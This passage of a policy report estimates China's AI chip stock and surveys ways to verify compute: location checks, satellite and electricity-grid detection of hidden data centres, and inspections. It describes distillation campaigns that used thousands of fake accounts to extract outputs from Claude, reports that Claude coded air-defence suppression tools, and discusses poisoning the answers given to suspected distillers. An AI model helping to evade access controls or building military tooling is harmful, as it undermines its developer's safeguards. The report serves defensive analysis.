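| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The low and high ends of the range for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high ones. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because all four estimates are unlikely to be far too low at once. A rough correction narrows it to about 2.2 to 4 million.

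A colleague at ChinaTalk made a separate estimate based on the computing power that Chinese models would need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk is still confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, as official Chinese figures usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

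These databases can contain large mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded that the group had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. That was nearly as much computing power as the group then attributed to China. Two weeks later, Epoch AI added an estimate of smuggled chips to its figures for China, so the earlier and later figures are not comparable.

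#### Legal imports

Legal imports are the easiest to estimate, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. Nvidia designed several chips for China that stayed just within the American rules of the time. The largest group is about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because Nvidia heavily cut their arithmetic speed. But the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth and runs trained models very well, so this count understates its value to a company with many users.

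In December 2025 the United States allowed sales of the more powerful H200. Chinese companies could order it only several months later, and only for certain institutions and uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026, which would raise the total for legal imports by less than a tenth.

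#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. At the export end, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell, a method from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

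The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch AI guessed that outsiders had found about a quarter of it, but considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 3 million at 10 per cent.

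A single case can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news that American prosecutors had charged people at the server maker Supermicro. Another case could lower the estimates. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and in late 2025 Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them. The missing chips made up more than a third of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations, although its model allowed for the possibility that none had reached China. Nvidia has since said that it identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

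Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. If the missing chips were in South-East Asia, analysts may only have to move them from the smuggled total to the rented one, and their estimate of China's overall computing power would hardly change.

Trade records offer a separate check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the importer has much less reason to hide the shipment than the exporter. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, though some of these are probably chips that Epoch AI had already counted. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit investigative group, used Chinese government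 records, trade data and company data to trace three smuggling routes. It thinks its count is almost certainly too low because it covered only six months of government records.

The newest figure is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported in December that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.1 million of them. Epoch AI's estimate is not far from this when extended by a year, since it would have grown to about 900,000 if smuggling in 2026 continued at half the pace of 2025.

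#### Huawei and other Chinese makers

Estimates of China's advanced chip production have differed by a factor of four or more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in June 2025 that China could make only 200,000 that year, according to The Wire China. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output alone at 800,000. Market data support the higher figure. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips, and Huawei accounted for about half of Chinese makers' sales in 2025, according to figures that Chan cites.

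The definition of production may explain part of the gap. Many of Huawei's 910C chips contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled or obtained through smuggling. It could therefore sell far more chips than Chinese factories could have made from scratch.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is almost as much as ChinaTalk counted for all Chinese makers up to early 2026, but less than 4 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. Half of the Huawei chips use slower memory, and only about 240,000 use fast memory made in China. Epoch AI thinks the stockpile of foreign-made fast memory will run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made fast memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

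Chan thinks the main bottleneck is the factories that make the logic dies. Chinese firms hope to raise output of advanced wafers fivefold within one or two years. If Epoch AI is right, that expansion will add little computing power until memory makers catch up. Governments should therefore watch CXMT, China's largest memory maker, at least as closely as SMIC, the main manufacturer of Huawei's dies.

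#### Chips rented abroad

Rental is probably the largest of China's four sources of computing power, and the evidence for it is the weakest. ChinaTalk's estimate depends heavily on a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available to rent. That figure is an upper limit on what Chinese firms could be renting, but it is too high to help much. Only the cloud companies' customer records could narrow the range.

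The delay in sending data over long distances becomes a serious problem when a Chinese firm tries to combine small clusters of these overseas chips in several countries. Within one cluster, the chips mostly exchange data with one another, so it hardly matters that the engineers are in Beijing. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use the chips for large training runs because of this delay, but that objection applies mainly to combined clusters. One of ChinaTalk's readers suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

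In October, ServerNews (2026) relayed a forecast from the South China Morning Post that Chinese firms would rent 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. That forecast may already be out of date because the law on such rentals is changing. On 11 November 2026, Grunewald described them as generally legal, provided that neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Five days later, the Commerce Department issued its interim rule on remote access, and Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act.

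China's total computing power by the end of 2026 was probably closer to 4 million H100-equivalents than to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million, unless the new rule has already cut rentals sharply. The higher figure includes Huawei's expected output for 2026 and another year of smuggling.

### Checking where chips are

Governments could replace some of this guesswork by making chips report their location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to check where chips are. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any chips. Alternatively, a chip can answer signals from servers in known places, and its reply time limits how far it can be from each server.

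Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a message from a server in Singapore to a chip and back takes 5 milliseconds for the round trip, the chip must be within roughly 500 kilometres of the server. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy, so the owner has to show that the chip is near an approved server.

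In the United States, Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips for export. At the end of October 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) still described the checks as an option that American policymakers increasingly favoured. Existing export rules restrict who may receive chips, and the government relies heavily on sellers to notice suspicious buyers.

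Both methods have weaknesses. Inspections depend on the reliability of the inspector. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Each chip that reports its own location needs a secret digital key, and someone who extracts that key can make another device answer from an approved place. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips will probably need better protection against tampering.

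Customers may also distrust the feature. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips. If customers see American chips as surveillance devices, some will buy Huawei's instead.

The larger problem for monitoring is that location checks would cover so little. They wouldn't work on Chinese chips or older smuggled ones that lack the feature. A chip in Johor that ByteDance uses would pass, because it would be where its owner said it was. The checks would mainly improve future estimates of smuggling. A smuggler could keep a chip offline, but a government could count the chips that stopped responding and use that number as an upper limit on new diversion, which it doesn't have now.

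### From computing power to capability

An estimate of a company's chips is a less reliable guide to its models than many people assume, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. If it used all of them, training on the same data would have taken 18 times as much computing. Chan describes similar savings at other Chinese firms, such as Moonshot, which uses less precise numbers to make its models cheaper to run.

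If better methods cut the training compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a firm with a tenth of its rival's training compute would match the rival's current model in about two years. The best estimate of the Chinese lag in mid-2026 was six to eight months. At the rate assumed above, a seven-month lag would correspond to less than a twofold difference in training compute. Yet American companies' total stock of chips is many times larger than China's. The lag is this short partly because companies use most of their chips for other work and can concentrate the rest on one model, and partly because Chinese firms learn from American papers and models.

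Distillation weakens the inference further, because it gives a firm some of the benefit of computing that another company paid for. A strong model from a small firm is therefore not good evidence that the firm has a hidden cluster. Chan argues that distillation can't explain all of Chinese firms' progress, because it can improve a model only so far and the firms' papers contain genuine innovations.

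The next year may show how much access to foreign chips and models matters. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says that in November 2026 Washington and American developers moved against smuggling, rental abroad and distillation at the same time. If China falls further behind in 2027, that will suggest at least one of these was important, though it will be hard to tell which.

Computing power remains a good guide to how much a firm can do. However efficient its methods are, it needs chips to test new ideas and to run its models for customers. Chips will matter even more if AI takes over much of AI research, a possibility that Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats as central to the debate over American controls. A firm with ten times as many chips as a rival could then run far more AI researchers, even if their models were equally good.

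H100-equivalents are a poor measure of this second kind of capacity, because running a model depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a new index that accounts for both. On that index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while arithmetic speed grew 2.6 times. Governments that worry about large numbers of agents should therefore record a company's memory bandwidth as well as its H100-equivalents.

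Governments can be most confident when they use chip estimates to rule things out. A firm with only the 2,048 H800 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 would need almost five years to perform 10^26 FLOP at the same speed. If analysts are sure that the firm neither owns nor rents other chips, they can dismiss a rumour that it will finish a training run of that size by the spring.

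## Finding large and hidden data centres

A firm may have more chips than sales and trade figures indicate, so analysts also look for the data centres that house them. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, and nearly all of it turns into heat. Its power and cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Small data centres look much like ordinary buildings, and finding them requires help that a rival country is unlikely to give.

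### From a news report to a number of chips

Analysts usually learn of a possible data centre from other sources before they look for it in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the group finds candidate sites mainly through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked for freshly cleared land in images of the county. They then compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

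In the United States, permits supply many of the details. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit. The permit documents list the number and size of the generators, whose total capacity is often close to the site's peak power demand, though the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup. Other countries publish fewer of these documents, so analysts of Chinese sites have to rely more on images and on announcements by companies and local governments.

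Three things together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Chinese substations are often indoors, but the cables still come out of the building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

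Analysts then count and measure the cooling units. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. From this it estimates IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment uses:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because the cooling units also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts. To estimate the number of chips, analysts divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by servers and the network.

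These estimates are rough. Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time, so a site that it puts at 100 megawatts probably has between 70 and 140. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. When the group applied its cooling-tower model to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because the units were air-cooled condensers. The method also estimates capacity, not consumption, which Epoch AI puts at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity on average.

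On 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range from 30 to 79 per cent. Most of its sites are in the United States. If a rumoured Chinese site isn't in the database, that is weak evidence that the site doesn't exist.

### Watching a site grow

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, in northern China.

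| Date | What the images showed | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 running | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 also running | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 also running | 170 MW | 81,000 |

Analysts can often tell whether a data centre is running. Satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. At Horinger, Epoch AI also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for parked cars.

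The first building was running 20 months after land clearing began. Building 6 was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028. Few other sources give a government more than a year's notice of a large increase in a rival's computing power. The chip count is less certain than the dates. For Building 6, Epoch AI took a reported capacity of 100,000 Huawei chips and subtracted about a quarter, because that share of the racks in the area is reportedly empty.

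According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Images also let analysts check what companies announce. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna reported that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished on 3 April, and that the visible steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it had also promised to have the site running by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave a target date of December 2026 for the first phase alone.

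TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site it is building in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's projection for Building 6 assumes the same type of chip. By Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek's chips would supply about 78,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the whole Horinger campus has now, and need almost 300 megawatts. Analysts should easily be able to follow a site of that size by satellite once they know roughly where it is.

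The second report, James's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, gives no location. If the domestic chips in Z.ai's disclosed cluster need about as much power as Huawei's, 100,000 of them would use less than a fifth of a gigawatt. Either the gigawatt is the site's planned capacity, or Z.ai has far more chips than it has disclosed. Images could probably show which is true, but somebody would have to find the site first.

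The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are much better for following construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one, because data centres vary and many look generic. The trained imagery analyst who wrote the assessment had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the conclusion comes from someone familiar with the method.

Heat images may help governments find data centres. Scher and Thiergart point out that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips run constantly. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that can take heat images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, fine enough to pick out parts of a site. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

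### Why the building does not reveal the user

A company can rent space or chips in a data centre without changing anything that a satellite can see. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, much larger than Horinger. The group estimates the site's IT power at 221 megawatts and has dated the construction of each building. It names ByteDance as the likely owner and user of the chips, but marks both entries "speculative".

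A wrong guess about the owner can also make the chip count wrong. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the presumed owner has been buying. It estimates that the Ulanqab site has 123,000 H100-equivalents, assuming it contains Huawei's 910C chips. If it contained Nvidia H100s instead, the same electrical power would run roughly 150,000 of them.

Images also do not show what the chips are doing. The people who described DeepSeek's planned site to Bloomberg said that the company would use the chips to run models for customers and had no current plans to train on them. An analyst who saw only the buildings could easily conclude that DeepSeek was preparing for an enormous training run. To learn who uses a site and for what, governments need other evidence, such as the disclosure of how much MiniMax planned to buy from Alibaba's cloud business.

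### The ten-megawatt limit

In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four sites below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Ten megawatts is enough to power about 10,000 H100s.

Four misses are too few to show that the program cannot find small sites. If it could find half of them, it would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. Searching a whole country also requires a very low rate of false alarms. A program that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads for every million buildings checked.

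A detection limit near 10 megawatts does, however, have a good physical basis. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants are economic only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. Data centres that use less power are harder to identify because they have the same cooling equipment as neighbouring buildings.

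| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | If nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very large outdoor plant | Satellites should find it |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Satellites will mostly find it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder to find |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Nothing distinctive to see |

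Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The figure also depends on the chips. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so 10 megawatts would power only about 5,000 H100-equivalents using such Huawei chips. Newer Nvidia chips are more efficient, so the same power would support more. There are also exceptions above 10 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI thinks one can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

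Deliberate concealment makes every method less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out with full confidence a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that underwater sites are a comparatively unlikely means of evasion and would be most visible during construction and maintenance.

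A lot of important AI work can be done in data centres too small for satellites to detect reliably. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 needed only about 3 megawatts, and research needs even less. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind V3 and Meta's Llama 3 on fewer than eight H100-equivalents each. Satellites are therefore suited to detecting the largest training runs and the computing power to serve millions of users, but they can't show that a rival has stopped doing research.

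### Searching the electricity grid

Electricity meters can reveal sites that are far too small for satellites to spot. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers a developer who splits a training run among many sites, each with 16 H100s. With cooling, such a site draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, about as much as 20 American homes. A small site with its own meter would stand out because most businesses use far more power when open than when closed. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, fewer than 1 per cent had demand anywhere near as steady as that of AI chips.

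Utilities already look for hidden electricity use. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at as many as 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as 16 H100 chips. The utility BC Hydro compared the power flowing into parts of its network with the readings on customers' meters and traced the difference. It cut annual theft by more than 80 per cent.

The search is harder when a hidden site shares the meter of a larger business, because inspectors then have to visit the possible hosts. Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 places that could host a 16-chip site. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, spread over two years, would need about 130 of them. If inspectors choose a host at random, the chance that it contains a hidden site is 130 in 235,000, or about one in 1,800. The number of visits, n, that gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site follows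 from the chance that all of them fail:

(1 − 130/235,000)^n = 0.05

This gives about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year over two years. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a large country could manage this many. On average, the 5,400 visits would find only three of the 130 sites. Inspectors would then know that a secret network existed, but they would have to find the other sites by ordinary investigation.

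Parshall uses American data and assumes that the meter readings are honest and that all the power comes from the grid. Parshall also assumes that a host's average load is at least five times that of the hidden site, on the reasoning that the extra load would be noticeable at a smaller business. Finally, the result depends on every visit to a host with a hidden site finding it. The table shows how some other assumptions change the result.

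| Case | Hidden sites | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main case, 10^26 FLOP | 130 | 2,700 |
| Inspectors overlook half of the sites they visit | 130 | 5,400 |
| Parshall's worst case for inspectors | 130 | 6,700 |
| Smaller run, 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,000 |
| Smaller run, worst case | 13 | 40,000 |

A smaller training run is harder to catch because it uses fewer sites. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would need only four or five such sites over two years, and inspectors would have to make more than 50,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding one. Random inspection is therefore a reasonable way to enforce a limit on very large training runs, but a poor way to enforce one on small runs. Inspectors could do better by starting with suspicious-looking hosts. If meter data safely ruled out half of the 235,000 hosts, they would need half as many visits.

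How certain detection has to be depends on what a cheat hopes to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from inspection theory, under which cheating pays only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, a 50 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter it, which would take about 1,250 visits. If the gain is 19 times the penalty, the chance has to be 95 per cent. A government that thought a secret model would decide a war might value the model at more than 19 times the penalty. More inspections would do little to deter such a government unless the penalty also rose.

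### What needs the rival's consent

Parshall's inspectors work in their own country and use its utilities' records. A government searching a rival's territory can take satellite pictures and read public documents without permission, but most methods of finding small sites need the rival's help.

| Method | What the rival has to allow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing | Unreliable below about 10 MW |
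| Aircraft and drones | Use of its airspace | See only the outside of a building |
| Electricity records | Access to utilities' data | The rival could alter the data |
| Chip registers | Declarations by chip owners | Omit chips that nobody declares |
| Inspections | Entry to private and state property | Need either a lead or thousands of visits |

The methods miss fewer sites when combined. If satellites would miss a certain site 30 per cent of the time and electricity records would miss it 40 per cent of the time, both would miss it only 12 per cent of the time, provided their errors are independent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) likewise proposes using satellite images mainly to choose which suspect sites to inspect. For declared sites, it also proposes a check borrowed from the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which inspectors compare a building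 with its plans to look for hidden rooms.

Arms control began with monitoring methods that needed little consent. Treaties from SALT I (1972) to New START (2010, now expired) allowed each side to use its "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and banned interference with them. The ban was the more valuable part, because both superpowers would have used their satellites anyway.

Satellites are better for monitoring missiles than for monitoring AI. In July 2021 an independent analyst publicly identified a field of missile silos near Hami in western China, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. Missile silos have no civilian use, so recognising them was enough to show what the site was for. Recognising a data hall in Inner Mongolia would not show whether it was being used to train a frontier model or recommend videos.

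The record of intrusive inspections is less encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and that state may not refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this right. The threat of inspection may still deter cheating, but governments shouldn't assume that a rival would open thousands of businesses to foreign inspectors because a treaty required it. Electricity records would be almost as sensitive, since they would also show how busy the rival's arms factories were.

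American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The meeting ended without a joint statement, and neither government announced any exchange of data on chips or data centres.

If the two governments want to exchange information, a list of all data centres above 10 megawatts would be a sensible start. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 such sites worldwide. That was probably an undercount, especially for China, and there must be many more by now, but the list would still be short enough to check. Each side could compare the other's list with its own satellite images, without sending anyone into a building. A large site missing from the list would be a good reason to ask for an inspection.

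## Collecting evidence from companies at home

A government's own companies sometimes know who uses a data centre and why, which satellites rarely show. American firms sell to, buy from and compete with Chinese AI developers, and all of this produces records in the United States. A model developer logs the questions that suspicious accounts send. A cloud provider knows who rents its chips and for how many hours. Investors see the financial accounts of private firms, and business customers find out how well a foreign model does real work.

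Data-labelling firms, which write and grade training examples, know which skills a client wants to improve. They earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories, according to a Forbes figure cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). If the true figure is even half that, their orders would be one of the better guides to what Chinese firms plan to train next.

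### What American developers found in their logs

The best-documented case is distillation. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been targets, according to Lawfare. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic gave the most detail, and the counts it reported grew quickly during the year.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Reported |
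|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | 151 million | September 2026 |

The first three figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the June figure from a letter to senators and White House officials, and the September figure from Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). The two Alibaba figures may overlap.

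Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread their requests over thousands of fake accounts. The campaign in the June letter used almost 25,000 accounts over about 45 days. Each account averaged roughly 26 exchanges a day, which an ordinary programmer could easily send, so Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill.

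Anthropic compared internet addresses, technical infrastructure and request metadata to work out who was behind the February campaigns. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff.

Anthropic could also see from the logs what each firm was working on. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a rubric. Such grades supply the reward signal for reinforcement learning. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model of its own, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A government would have had few other ways to learn, before MiniMax released its model, that the firm was concentrating on coding agents.

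Developers' records can reveal military users too. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reported that Claude had coded 16 tools for suppressing air defences as part of work directed at Taiwan.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber defence agency CISA and the FBI, published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

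| Company | Period | American models targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT |

The agencies are specific about the targets but explain much less about how they identified the culprits. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, arguing mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show how badly the companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models.

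Some of the details also look wrong. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after both DeepSeek models came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but Sonnet 4.5 still falls outside the period they gave. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download without a fake account.

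The most striking claim is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Those 37 days were enough time for the data to influence the last stages of training, but not enough to build the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the claim some support, because it mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model.

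### How China and the companies replied

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Chen and Li, who write for the state-run Global Times, added that the advisory provided no evidence.

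The ministry had gone further in July, after American accusations about K3. In a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. It also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, which is true but doesn't address the main complaint about fake accounts and evasion of Anthropic's regional ban.

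The companies have said little in public. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the June letter. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers those models had written. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain the accounts that Anthropic later traced to DeepSeek's researchers.

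### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A developer's logs show what a rival asked for, but they don't show what the rival's model learned from the answers. The volumes are small compared with the text used in pre-training. If each exchange yields 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 300 million tokens, or 0.002 per cent of the 14.8 trillion used to pre-train V3. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to about 300 billion tokens, around 1 per cent of the amount Z.ai used for GLM-5.3-Flash.

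Small amounts of data can matter a lot in later training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly written with R1, to turn much smaller models into good reasoners, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges with Claude could be quite useful.

Experts disagree about the overall effect. Mahmood told the House China committee that Chinese companies' successes should increasingly be seen in the context of a state-backed campaign to steal American technology. The think tank SCSP is more cautious. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, it recognises genuine Chinese engineering gains and points out that benchmark scores can't distinguish these from the effects of distillation.

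SCSP's own chart gives reason to doubt that distillation is the core of Chinese progress. It shows the gap between the American and Chinese frontiers on Epoch AI's capability index falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widening to about 9 by November. Most of the catching up therefore came before the largest distillation campaigns that American firms have documented. But earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed because developers were not looking for it as hard.

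In an April 2026 memo reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as developers get better at blocking distillation. If he is right, firms that depend on distillation should fall behind when they lose access, though simultaneous curbs on smuggled and rented chips will make it harder to tell which caused the decline.

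Developers could test more directly whether their models' answers are being used to train a rival's model. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that leaked Anthropic code included a routine for poisoning models trained to copy its product, and the joint advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A developer could add harmless but distinctive errors to those answers, then look for the errors in the rival's next open-weight model. Finding them would be strong evidence that the answers had been used in training, though it wouldn't show how much they had helped.

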